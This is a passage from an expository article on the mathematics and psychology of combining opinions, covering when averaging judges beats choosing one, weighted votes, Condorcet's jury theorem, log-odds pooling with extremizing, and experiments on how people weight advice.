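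If two judges' errors are independent and the weaker judge's error variance is $m$ times the stronger's, the average of their estimates has $(1+m)/4$ times the stronger judge's error variance. This factor is more than 1 only if $m$ is more than 3, a threshold that Bednarik and Schultze (2015) also derive in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. For example, if the stronger judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the weaker judge's must have one above 17.3 before choosing the stronger judge beats averaging, even when the stronger judge is identified perfectly.

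The threshold falls quickly as the advisers' errors become more correlated. A spread of 13.0 is enough at a correlation of 0.5, and 10.5 is enough at 0.9. The figure for 0.5 agrees with the PAR model's result for an accuracy ratio of 1.3, since estimates whose normal errors have that correlation bracket the truth a third of the time.

The larger the panel, the more accurate one judge must be, relative to the others, to beat the panel's average. Suppose one judge stands out from a panel of $N$ whose other members are equally accurate, and all the errors are independent. The standout beats the average only if each of the others has more than $N+1$ times the standout's error variance, which means six times in a panel of five and eleven times in a panel of ten. Correlated errors limit how high this ratio must be. In a very large panel with a correlation of $r$, the others' variance must be more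 than $1/r$ times the standout's, or 3.3 times at a correlation of 0.3. At that correlation, one economist could beat the average of hundreds, but only if the others' errors had a standard deviation more than 1.8 times as large.

### Any weights against any way of picking

The PAR model covers two judges, and the finance chief's newspaper printed about 50 forecasts. Davis-Stober and colleagues work with any number of judges, who may have biases and correlated errors. They also allow any set of weights and any way of picking. In their definition of a wise crowd, the random pick may favor some judges over others. If judge $i$ gives the estimate $x_i$ and the truth is $T$, a crowd with weights $w_i$ is wise when

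$$E\left[\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i - T\Big)^2\right] < \sum_i p_i\,E\left[(x_i - T)^2\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of picking judge $i$ and $E$ stands for the average over many questions. Equal chances give the average judge. A decision maker who is certain whom to follow has a chance of 1 on one judge and 0 on the rest. Anyone with partial knowledge is in between, so the left side describes how someone combines opinions and the right side describes how well someone chooses.

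Equal weights don't always satisfy the condition, but Davis-Stober and colleagues prove that some set of weights, fixed before the event, always does. For example, each judge's weight can equal the chance of picking that judge. Squared error is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the weighted average's expected error can't exceed that of picking one judge with those chances. Take the two forecasters with a correlation of 0.5, and suppose the finance chief picks the stronger one 80 percent of the time. Her expected squared error is 125, compared with 118.75 from averaging. Suppose she instead gives 80 percent of the weight to the judge she would have picked. If that is the stronger judge, her expected error is 97, lower than that judge's own. If it is the weaker judge, it is 172, compared with 225 for choosing that judge alone. She can't know which case she is in, but her expected error across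 both is 112, lower than from choosing one judge or weighting them equally.

Their main result is that, even when judges are biased and correlated, choosing a highly skilled judge is expected to be more accurate than taking the simple average only if the decision maker selects that judge "nearly deterministically". Suppose that in a panel of five unbiased judges, one judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the other four judges' errors have a standard deviation of 15, and the correlation between every two judges is 0.5. The average has a mean squared error of 118, so choosing one judge is more accurate only if the decision maker picks the best judge more than about 86 percent of the time. A random pick would succeed 20 percent of the time.

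Near certainty about who is best is needed only when the gaps in skill are ordinary. If the other four judges have a spread of 30, the average's mean squared error rises to 412, and picking the best judge 61 percent of the time is enough to match it. Plato's Socrates had this kind of case in mind, where one person really understands the matter and the others hardly do.

Davis-Stober and colleagues also find that a crowd gains most when its members' judgments systematically differ as much as possible, whereas popular accounts recommend recruiting independent judges. In the two-judge example, a correlation of −0.5 gives the average a mean squared error of 43.75, about half the error with independent judges. Recruiting people with opposite biases also helps. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) gives the example of an environmentalist and a company employee who both honestly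 assess what an industrial development would do to a natural habitat.

Negatively correlated errors are harder to get in a larger group. When two people make opposite errors, a third can't make errors opposite to both. If every pair in a group of $N$ judges has the same correlation, the lowest possible value is $-1/(N-1)$, which is −0.25 for five judges and −0.11 for ten. A recruiter looking for negative correlation will therefore mostly find it in pairs.

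### Rough weights

Soll and Larrick compared only averaging and choosing because the two strategies are simple and accounted for about two thirds of the strategies people used in their experiments. Bednarik and Schultze added a third strategy, giving more weight to the judge who seems better without ignoring the other. For independent, unbiased errors, the best weights are inversely proportional to the error variances. The forecasters with spreads of 10 and 15 should get 69 and 31 percent of the weight, which gives a mean squared error of 69.2, lower than the average's 81.25 and the stronger judge's 100.

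A decision maker rarely knows the judges' variances exactly, so Bednarik and Schultze worked out what happens when she misjudges their ratio. Suppose the weaker judge's variance is $m$ times the stronger's, but she thinks it is $k$ times and sets her weights accordingly. Her weighted average beats the stronger judge alone if $k$ is more than $(m-1)/2$. It beats the simple average if $k$ is between 1 and $(3m-1)/(3-m)$ or, when $m$ is 3 or more, if $k$ is anything above 1.

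| True ratio of variances, $m$ | Best weight on the stronger judge | Perceived ratios $k$ at which rough weights beat both averaging and the stronger judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 55% | 1 to 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1 to 2.3 |
| 2.25 | 69% | 1 to 7.7 |
| 3 | 75% | any above 1 |
| 9 | 90% | any above 4 |

Rough weights beat both averaging and choosing one adviser when the gap in accuracy is moderate or large and the decision maker has a fair idea of its size. When the gap is small, she can easily overstate it, so averaging is safer. If the weaker adviser's variance is 2.25 times the stronger's, she could believe it to be seven times as large and still do better with weights than with either alternative.

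Choosing beats rough weights when the decision maker knows which judge is stronger but badly underestimates a large gap between them. If the spreads are 10 and 30 but she believes the variances differ by a factor of only 1.5, she gives the stronger judge 60 percent of the weight and gets a mean squared error of 180, compared with 100 from using the stronger judge alone.

If someone is wrong about who is better, rough weights are always less accurate than averaging, but still much more accurate than choosing. Suppose she has her own estimate and an adviser's. Her error variance is 200 and the adviser's is 100, but she believes hers is smaller by a factor of 1.5. Averaging would give an error variance of 75. Rough weights, with 60 percent on her own estimate, would give 88, and ignoring the adviser would leave it at 200.

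Another strategy is to average until one judge seems more than three times as accurate as the other, and then to choose that judge. This works very well for someone who sees the ratio correctly. But suppose a decision maker with an error variance of 100 has an adviser with a variance of 120, and she thinks she is 3.6 times as accurate as the adviser. She will ignore the adviser and keep her variance of 100, when rough weights based on that ratio would have given her 67 and averaging 55. Bednarik and Schultze found rough weights better than this switching rule over a wide range of cases, mainly because the rule leads people to choose when they shouldn't.

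*Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* extends the result to panels of any size. If the judges are independent and unbiased, a weighted average is more accurate than a simple average whenever each judge's weight lies between an equal share and the best weight for that judge. This holds even if the weights rank some judges in the wrong order. For judges with error variances of 100, 200 and 400, the best weights are 57, 29 and 14 percent. Weights of 39, 29 and 32 percent give the worst judge more weight than the second best, but the mean squared error is still 73, compared with 78 for equal weights.

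Weighting judges by spread alone can make the combined estimate worse, because a consistent judge may still be biased. Suppose four judges have no bias and a spread of 10, while a fifth has a spread of only 5 but averages about 10 too high. Weights based on spread alone would give the fifth judge half the total weight. The panel's mean squared error would then be 37.5, against 21 for a simple average. A decision maker who has past results should correct the fifth judge's bias before weighting, or else base the weights on total squared error.

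### Correlated errors and short records

Bednarik and Schultze conclude that nobody should ever ignore a judge completely, but this holds only for independent errors. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, give the best weight for two unbiased judges whose errors have a correlation $r$. If $s$ is the stronger judge's spread divided by the weaker's, the stronger judge should get

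$$\frac{1 - rs}{1 + s^2 - 2rs}$$

For spreads of 10 and 15 and a correlation of 0.5, the stronger judge gets 86 percent of the weight and the mean squared error is 96.4, hardly better than the 100 from using the stronger judge alone. When the correlation reaches $s$, the ratio of the two spreads (here 0.67), the best weight on the weaker judge is zero, and above that it is negative. At a correlation of 0.8 it is −24 percent, so the combined estimate moves away from the weaker judge's, whose errors tend to be larger versions of the stronger judge's. Someone who rules out negative weights should therefore choose the stronger judge whenever the error correlation is at least $s$. This is the clearest case for choosing, but it requires judges who share most of their errors and a decision maker who knows which of them is better.

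The decision maker has to learn the spreads and the correlation from past results, and short records can mislead. If two judges are equally accurate and have independent, normally distributed errors, the chance that one appears to have at least twice the other's error variance is about 29 percent after ten questions and about 3 percent after 40. Compared with averaging, weighting the judges by a false ratio of 2 raises the mean squared error by 11 percent, and choosing the judge who appears better doubles it.

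Weights that allow for correlation are more sensitive to estimation errors. Huang and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Winkler and Clemen that the estimated weights can vary wildly, especially when two judges are almost equally accurate and their errors are highly correlated. Suppose both judges' errors have a spread of 10 and a correlation of 0.9, but one judge's spread appears 20 percent larger in the records. The formula then gives 129 percent of the weight to the judge who appears more accurate and −29 percent to the other. The mean squared error is 107, compared with 100 for either judge alone and 95 for their average.

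Huang and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether the records are long enough to trust a given set of weights. The test first assumes that the simple average is better. It finds the combination of biases, spreads and correlations that fits the records best under that assumption, then calculates how likely such judges would be to produce records that favor the weights. The decision maker keeps the simple average unless that probability is very low. In their simulations with small samples, the test made fewer errors than cross-validation, the common method of checking the weights on records that were not used to set them.

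## The mathematics of majority votes and combined probabilities

Some questions are answered with a yes or no instead of a number, such as whether a scan shows a tumor, a defendant is guilty, or the economy will shrink next year. Votes carry less information than estimates do. Two estimates that miss by 10 in opposite directions average to the exact truth, but two wrong votes can't cancel out because both are for the same wrong answer. A majority vote therefore corrects individual mistakes only when most voters are right.

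### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and the voters' mistakes are independent. If $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority of an odd number of voters is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 100 percent.

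With five voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, exactly three are right 34.6 percent of the time, exactly four 25.9 percent and all five 7.8 percent. The majority is therefore right 68.3 percent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other panels.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 24.7% | 2.1% |
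| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 59.3% | 63.3% | 84.4% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 97.9% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 98.8% | above 99.9% |

Adding two voters to the panel of five shows why size helps. The new voters can change the result only if the five have split three to two. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the five split three to two for the wrong answer 23.0 percent of the time. Both new voters are right in 36 percent of those cases and reverse the result, which gains 8.3 percentage points. The five split three to two for the right answer 34.6 percent of the time, and both new voters are wrong in 16 percent of those cases, which loses 5.5 points. The panel of seven is therefore right 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 68.3 percent for the panel of five.

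When each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, every added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so the best panel is a single voter.

### Votes that go wrong together

If everyone always votes the same way, Condorcet's theorem fails. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* points out that the majority is then right with probability $p$ regardless of the number of voters. Real panels fall somewhere between this case and independence. Secret ballots don't remove the correlation, because voters who never speak to each other can still have seen the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared witness reports, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room as reasons voters make the same mistakes.

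Suppose that three quarters of trials are straightforward, and each juror is right 70 percent of the time in them. In the remaining quarter, a convincing witness lies, and each juror is right only 30 percent of the time. Each juror is right 60 percent of the time overall, and jurors err independently within any one trial. A jury of five is then right 66.8 percent of the time, a jury of 11 is right 71.1 percent, and a jury of 101 is right 75.0 percent. If each juror instead had a 60 percent chance of being right in every trial, the jury of 101 would be right 97.9 percent of the time. No jury can do better than 75 percent in the first case, because a very large jury gets almost every straightforward trial right and almost every trial with a lying witness wrong.

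Jurors' votes are independent within each kind of trial, but applying Condorcet's theorem to each kind separately requires every juror to be right more than half the time in each one, including trials with a lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It favors a weaker theorem, in which larger groups become more reliable but not infallible. This theorem requires questions that voters get right 70 percent of the time to be at least as common as questions they get right 30 percent of the time, and likewise for 60 and 40 percent and every other pair that adds up to 100.

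### Weighting votes by accuracy

Condorcet also assumed that voters are equally good. If one voter is right 80 percent of the time and two others are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority of the three is right only 74.4 percent of the time. In 67.2 percent of cases the best voter is right and at least one other agrees with her, and in another 7.2 percent she is wrong but both others are right. Anyone who knew which voter was best would do better to follow her.

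Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found the best way to count votes of unequal quality in 1982. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof. A voter who is right 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1 of being right, and a voter at 60 percent has odds of 1.5 to 1. If the strong voter says yes and both weaker voters say no, the votes favor yes by a factor of 4 and no by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so yes is the more probable answer. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each vote should have the weight

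$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The strong voter's weight is 1.39 and each weaker voter's is 0.41. The two weaker voters have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can't outvote her, and the best weighted vote of the three always matches hers. Three weaker voters can't outvote her either, since their combined weight is 1.22. Four can if they are unanimous, since theirs is 1.62.

| Voters at 60% beside one at 80% | Simple majority | Strong voter alone | Best weights |
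|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.4% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 80% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 79.4% | 80% | 83.3% |
| 12 | 80.6% | 80% | 84.2% |

The strong voter alone is more accurate than a simple majority until twelve weaker voters join her. A vote with the best weights is never less accurate than she is, but with four weaker voters it is only half a percentage point more accurate.

With only two voters, a weighted vote can't be more accurate than the better voter alone. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that the best rule is to follow the more accurate of the two. If they agree, the weights don't matter, and if they disagree, the vote with more weight wins. By contrast, the average of two judges' numerical estimates is often more accurate than the better judge's estimate.

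The formula gives zero weight to a voter who is right half the time and a negative weight to one who is right less often, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes. A voter who is right 30 percent of the time is as useful as one who is right 70 percent of the time, if the decision maker knows to reverse the vote.

The weights are optimal only if the voters err independently and both answers are equally likely before anyone votes. The second condition is easy to relax by adding the logarithm of the more common answer's starting odds to the sum, as if it were another vote. Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption.

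In practice, the decision maker also has to estimate each voter's accuracy from past results. After ten questions, there is a 22 percent chance that a voter with 60 percent accuracy will have done at least as well as one with 80 percent accuracy. A voter who has been right three times out of three has infinite estimated odds, so the formula would let that voter decide every vote. Berend and Kontorovich show that when the accuracies are unknown, no rule is best for all possible accuracies. For short records they analyze a more cautious weight, the share of past answers that were right minus one half. This limits the damage from a lucky streak, but it also limits the influence of a real expert. Five voters at 60 percent would together outweigh one at 99 percent, while with logarithmic weights it would take twelve.

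### Why a smaller panel can beat a larger one

In the jury example, larger juries were better even though some trials were misleading, but that depends on the mix of questions. In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015) considered panels that vote on many questions, most of them easy and some misleading, without knowing in advance which are which. They found that a panel of moderate size often has the highest average accuracy, even when its members are drawn at random from a larger group of experts. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, gives the best size as around five to seven.

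*Social learning strategies* (Galesic, 2017) gives accuracy rates for four fields. Individual election forecasters were right on 88 percent of easy questions and 34 percent of misleading ones. The rates were 81 and 41 percent in medicine, 86 and 43 percent in economics, and 86 and 38 percent for general knowledge. The table uses the medical rates and assumes that 60 percent of the questions are easy.

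| Panel size | Right on easy questions | Right on misleading questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 41.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 69.0% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 33.5% | 70.4% |
| 7 | 97.2% | 30.9% | 70.7% |
| 11 | 99.1% | 26.9% | 70.2% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 3.4% | 61.4% |

A panel of seven already answers almost all the easy questions correctly, so extra members help little on those. On misleading questions, a small panel sometimes has a correct majority by chance, but this becomes rarer as the panel grows. The panel of 101 does worse than a single expert because it almost always follows the majority of the profession when that majority is wrong.

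These rates don't meet the requirement of the weaker jury theorem. Experts who are right 41 percent of the time on some questions would have to be right 59 percent of the time on at least as many others, but the remaining questions here are much easier than that. As more voters are added, the majority's accuracy on the easy questions therefore stops improving long before its accuracy on the misleading ones stops falling.

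According to Galesic and colleagues, moderately sized groups do best whenever easy questions are more common than misleading ones and experts' accuracy is further above 50 percent on the easy questions than it is below 50 percent on the misleading ones. These conditions aren't quite sufficient. If 60 percent of questions are easy and experts are right 95 percent of the time on those and 10 percent of the time on the misleading ones, one expert is right 61.0 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 60.7 percent of the time, and larger panels do worse still.

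The best size also rises with the share of easy questions. If 90 percent of the medical questions were easy, the best panel would have 15 members and be right 92.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 percent for seven members and 90.3 percent for 101. The result is a good reason not to expect much from a very large panel of voters, but it gives no fixed number to aim for. It also doesn't apply when someone can identify the misleading questions, as methods such as looking for the surprisingly popular answer try to do.

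### The mean, the median and the average of log-odds

A vote doesn't show how sure the voter is. Suppose three judges give a 90, a 45 and a 45 percent chance that a firm will default. Two of the three would vote no, but their mean probability is 60 percent. If each probability is accurate and rests on separate evidence, and default and survival were equally likely before any evidence, the correct combined probability is 86 percent.

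That last figure comes from multiplying odds, as with the weighted votes. A probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, and its *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of those odds. Log-odds are 0 at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below. A judge who accurately reports an 80 percent chance should get the same weight on that question as a voter who is right 80 percent of the time.

The simplest ways to combine probabilities are the mean, the median and the average of the log-odds converted back to a probability. If three judges say 60, 70 and 99 percent, the mean is 76.3 percent, the median is 70 percent and averaging log-odds gives 87.5 percent. If the third judge says 99.9 percent instead, the mean rises only to 76.6 percent and the median stays at 70, but averaging log-odds gives 93.8 percent. On the log-odds scale, the step from 99 to 99.9 percent is almost as large as the step from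 50 to 91. Averaging log-odds therefore gives a lot of weight to judges who are nearly certain, so its accuracy depends heavily on whether their confidence is justified. If one judge says exactly 0 or 100 percent, the result is that number, however many judges give less extreme forecasts.

The usual measure of accuracy here is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which count as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Since the Brier score is a squared error, the mean probability can never score worse than the judges do on average. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that this proof doesn't cover averaging log-odds. For example, if two judges say 50 and 99.9 percent and the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores average 0.62. Averaging their log-odds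 gives a probability of 96.9 percent and a score of 0.94, while averaging their probabilities gives a score of 0.56.

Under the logarithmic score, averaging log-odds does have such a guarantee. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) proves it for a family of rules ranging from the average of log-odds to the ordinary mean, and shows that it fails for rules that take the lowest or highest probability given to each outcome.

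Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why the mean forecast tends to be too close to 50 percent. If the evidence justifies 90 percent, a judge can overshoot by at most 10 points but undershoot by up to 90. Suppose three judges say 66.8, 90 and 97.6 percent, where the highest and lowest forecasts are equally far from 90 percent in log-odds. The median and the average of log-odds are both 90 percent, while the mean is only 84.8 percent. Small panels gain less from the median because it depends on only one or two of the forecasts.

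The choice of averaging method may matter little when the forecasts are similar. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, combined ten forecasts per question. The median and a mean that left out the highest and lowest forecasts did about as well as the plain mean.

### Extremizing

Suppose three judges each give a 70 percent chance that an event will happen. Taking the mean, the median or the average of log-odds gives 70 percent, but the right answer may be much higher, depending on what the judges know.

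Suppose three judges each put the probability of an event at 70 percent. If all three have read the same report and nothing else, the second and third forecasts add no information, and the combined probability is still 70 percent. If the event started with even odds and each judge has separate evidence, multiplying the three odds of 7 to 3 gives about 12.7 to 1, or 92.7 percent. Evidence is separate if, once we know whether the event will happen, knowing one judge's evidence doesn't help us predict another's.

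Forecasts alone don't show whether the forecasters relied on the same evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) illustrates this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it land heads. Each correctly gives a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If they saw the same flip, the combined probability is still 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it is 4/5.

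*Extremizing* means moving a combined probability away from 50 percent to allow for evidence that the judges don't share. The usual method multiplies the combined log-odds by a factor $a$, which turns a probability $p$ into

$$\frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

For the three judges at 70 percent, multiplying their average log-odds by a factor of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a factor of 3 gives 92.7 percent. If their evidence partly overlaps, the right factor is between 1 and 3, and a factor of 2 gives 84.5 percent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the factor should be larger when the evidence overlaps less, and calls averaging log-odds and then extremizing a state-of-the-art method.

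Forecasts from overconfident judges need less extremizing. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that if two judges with separate evidence both exaggerate their log-odds by the same factor, the extremizing factor should be divided by that amount. If the three judges at 70 percent have each doubled their log-odds, the extremizing factor falls from 3 to 1.5 and the combined probability is 78 percent.

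The starting probability also matters. Each judge's forecast already includes it, so multiplying the odds counts it several times. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) gives the example of an event with a starting probability of 80 percent and two judges with separate evidence who both say 8/9, or 89 percent. Multiplying their odds gives 98.5 percent, but the correct answer is 94.1 percent. For three judges who all say 70 percent on separate evidence, the effect can be dramatic:

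| Starting probability | Correct combined probability |
|---|---|
| 30% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 92.7% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 44.3% |

If the starting probability is 80 percent, each judge has found evidence against the event, and the three pieces of evidence together make it less likely than not. Extremizing away from 50 percent would therefore move the forecast in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes the correct adjustment as a move directly away from the starting probability.

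The evidence from real judges broadly fits the theory. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, describe two earlier data sets. In the first, the judges probably drew on different knowledge, and their mean estimate became steadily better at separating true statements from false ones as the number of judges rose from one to 21. In the second, the judges were more likely to share the same information. As their number rose from one to 60, their mean estimates matched actual frequencies more closely but barely improved at separating true statements from false ones. Ariely and colleagues also found that two to six judges are enough for a substantial improvement.

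Baron and colleagues found that extremizing improved the Brier scores of both mean and median forecasts of international events. Compression of the scale near 0 and 100 percent can't explain the improvement in the median. Baron and colleagues suggest that judges give moderate forecasts because they know they lack some of the relevant information, which is sensible for each judge but makes the group's forecast too moderate. In later research they found cases in which the best extremizing factor was below 1, presumably because the judges had been much too extreme.

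A forecaster therefore has to estimate the factor, and can get it wrong. The post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that it is an extra adjustable number, which a forecaster may fit to chance patterns in past data. Errors in either direction add equally to the expected Brier score, by the square of the gap between the stated and the correct probability. Saying 92.7 percent when the three judges have all read the same report adds 0.05, raising the expected score to 0.26, which is worse than always saying 50 percent. Saying 70 percent when their evidence is separate also adds 0.05, but the expected score is only 0.12.

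### The conflict with Bayesian updating

Some philosophers object to averaging probabilities at all. Other people's forecasts are evidence, and a decision maker who uses Bayes's rule to revise a probability in light of them will generally get a different answer from an average with fixed weights.

Suppose two forecasters see different flips of a coin that may be two-headed. One sees heads and puts the probability that it is two-headed at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 0. Seeing tails rules out a two-headed coin, so the correct combined probability is 0, but the mean is 1/3. A weighted average would be correct only if the first forecaster's weight were zero. If the forecasters had seen each other's flips instead, the second forecaster's weight would have to be zero, so no weights chosen in advance give the right answer in both cases.

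The conflict arises even when no one is certain. Suppose two experts start from the same probability as the decision maker and then learn different things. If the first says 60 percent, the decision maker should also believe 60 percent until the second speaks. Her probability after hearing both may be higher or lower, but it must average 60 percent over everything the second expert might say. If she plans to take the mean of the two forecasts, this works only if she expects the second forecast to average 60 percent. By the same reasoning, if she hears the second expert first, she must expect the first expert's forecast to average whatever the second said. Both conditions can hold only if the experts always give the same forecast, which makes averaging unnecessary.

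In practice, Bayes's rule requires information that decision makers rarely have. To apply it to 50 economists, the finance chief would need a probability for every combination of forecasts they might publish, both if a recession comes and if it doesn't. To set those probabilities, she would have to judge how far the economists' evidence overlaps. The mean requires none of this, and its Brier score is never worse than the economists' average Brier score. When their evidence is separate, the mean is usually not extreme enough, and extremizing it modestly can partly correct this.

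Tammet and colleagues show that averaging also gives the correct probability when the judges describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. If one economist gives a 20 percent chance of a recession assuming that an oil embargo ends, another gives 60 percent assuming that it continues, and both cases are equally likely, the chance of a recession is 40 percent. Multiplying the odds would wrongly give 27 percent, because it treats the two forecasts as separate pieces of evidence about the same situation.

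The choice of rule often makes no difference to a yes-or-no decision. For forecasts of 30 and 80 percent, the mean is 55 percent, averaging log-odds gives 57 percent and multiplying the odds gives 63 percent, so someone who acts on the more likely outcome would do the same under all three rules. The choice matters when mistakes in one direction are much worse than mistakes in the other. Suppose a firm will build a factory only if the chance of success is at least 90 percent, and three judges each put the chance at 70 percent. The firm should build if the judges' evidence is separate and the starting odds were even, but wait if they have all read the same report.

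## Experiments on whether people average or choose

People who are given several opinions often don't average them. Psychologists have studied this by asking people how accurate they expect an average to be, and by giving people advice and recording what they do with it.

### What people expect from an average

Suppose one economist's inflation forecasts always miss by 1 percentage point and another's always miss by 2. The average of the two forecasts misses by 1.5 points when both economists err in the same direction and by 0.5 when they err in opposite directions. If they err in opposite directions half the time, the average misses by 1 point overall, which is as good as the better economist. Many people would expect it to miss by 1.5.

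*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* reports four experiments on the mistake of expecting an averaged estimate to miss by as much as the average judge does. Many participants made this mistake in the first experiment, where they worked from summary data about the judges' accuracy, in the second, where they saw specific estimates, and in the third, where they reasoned about averaging in general terms. Fewer made it when they saw, or assumed, that the estimates bracketed the truth more often. In the second experiment, it also became less common when Larrick and Soll made the bracketing easier to see.

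The fourth experiment found two causes. Some participants used false rules of inference, and some were poor at *extensional reasoning*, which means checking a general claim by going through the cases it covers. In the inflation example, that would mean working out the average's error once for forecasts on the same side of the truth and once for forecasts on opposite sides. Someone who assumes that mixing a good forecast with a mediocre one must give a forecast of in-between quality doesn't check these cases.

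Larrick and Soll add that people may have few opportunities to learn the benefits of averaging. A manager who follows one consultant finds out how that consultant did, but not how the average would have done. Hindsight doesn't help much either. If two judges are equally accurate, with independent, unbiased and normally distributed errors, their average beats both of them on only about 30 percent of questions. On the rest, one judge is at least as close as the average, so choosing that judge looks in hindsight like the right decision. The advantage of averaging shows up only over many questions.

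In *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, which reports four studies, participants rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones, and they distinguished between them more when group size was salient. This is compatible with the mistake about averaging, since someone can trust a large group's verdict and still expect a strong forecast to become less accurate when averaged with a weak one.

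### Advice from one person

In most experiments on advice, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure how far the final answer moves toward the adviser's. If the participant first says 100, the adviser says 140, and the final answer is 112, the participant has moved 30 percent of the way, so the advice got a weight of 30 percent. If the two are equally good judges, each estimate should get a weight of 50 percent.

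People usually move less than halfway toward an adviser's estimate. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, cite a 1997 study by Harvey and Fischer in which participants moved about 20 to 30 percent of the way. *Seeking advice* calls this underweighting of other people's estimates the most consistent finding in the field.

An average weight of 30 percent on advice can result from very different behavior. Suppose two people and their advisers all have a mean squared error of 100, with independent and unbiased errors. One person always moves 30 percent of the way to the adviser's estimate, which reduces her mean squared error to 58. The other keeps his own estimate seven times out of ten and adopts the adviser's the other three times. His average weight on advice is also 30 percent, but his mean squared error stays at 100 because he never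 combines the two estimates.

Soll and Larrick therefore looked at individual answers in their 2009 experiments, and found that participants often chose one estimate instead of combining the two. In one experiment, participants kept their own estimate 36.1 percent of the time, took the adviser's 10.0 percent of the time and averaged the two 17.5 percent of the time. The rest of the time, they combined the two unequally. Soll and Larrick concluded that most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

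People are much more willing to average two estimates when neither is their own. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, had people either combine two other judges' estimates or revise their own estimate after seeing someone else's, with the same feedback about the accuracy of past judgments in both tasks. Participants averaged other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own.

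Soll and Mannes then tested two popular explanations for why participants gave extra weight to their own estimates. One is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. The other is that people believe they are better judges than others. Neither explanation adequately accounted for the extra weight.

### Looking for oneself or trusting the majority

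In these experiments, participants have usually formed an opinion before they receive advice. Yonah and Kessler (2021), in *They don't Know Better than I do*, tested whether people would hand a decision to a crowd before seeing the problem. Their participants watched a cloud of 150 dots and said whether it was drifting left or right. Only 5 percent of the dots moved together, and the rest moved at random, so participants were right about two thirds of the time. After each of ten practice rounds, they saw how 20 other observers had supposedly answered. The experimenters generated these answers by computer, using the accuracy of real observers in an earlier study.

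Participants then played a single round with a $2 bonus for the right answer. They could watch the dots or see the answers of the 20 observers, but not both. The majority of 20 such observers is right 91 percent of the time, so seeing the group's answers was the better choice. But 66 percent of the 106 participants in the first experiment chose to watch the dots. 79 percent of them were right, compared with 94 percent of the participants who chose to see the group's answers.

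Yonah and Kessler ran five versions of the experiment, and 64 percent of all participants preferred to look for themselves. In one version, the practice dots moved entirely at random, so participants agreed with the group only by chance, yet 45 percent still chose the dots for the bonus round. In another, the group had 200 members, and 52 percent chose the dots. Many participants also advised others to look for themselves.

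Those who chose the dots were more confident during practice than those who chose the group, with average ratings of 71 and 57 out of 100, but they were no more accurate. Confidence doesn't fully explain the choice, because random practice dots made people more willing to use the group's answers without making them significantly less confident. Some participants gave reasons that had little to do with accuracy. One wrote that they wanted the outcome to follow from their own choice, right or wrong.

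These participants look less foolish given that they never learned the correct answers during practice. They saw only whether the group agreed with them, so someone who often disagreed with the majority had no proof that the majority was right. They had to infer it, much as Condorcet did, from the fact that many people were answering independently and each was right more often than not.

### Several advisers at once

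People with two advisers as good as they are should give their own estimate a third of the weight, or a ninth with eight advisers. Yaniv and Milyavsky asked 170 students to date 24 historical events from the last 300 years. The students then saw two, four or eight estimates from other students and answered again, with a cash bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel later pointed out that the students gave the advisers' estimates about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight advisers.

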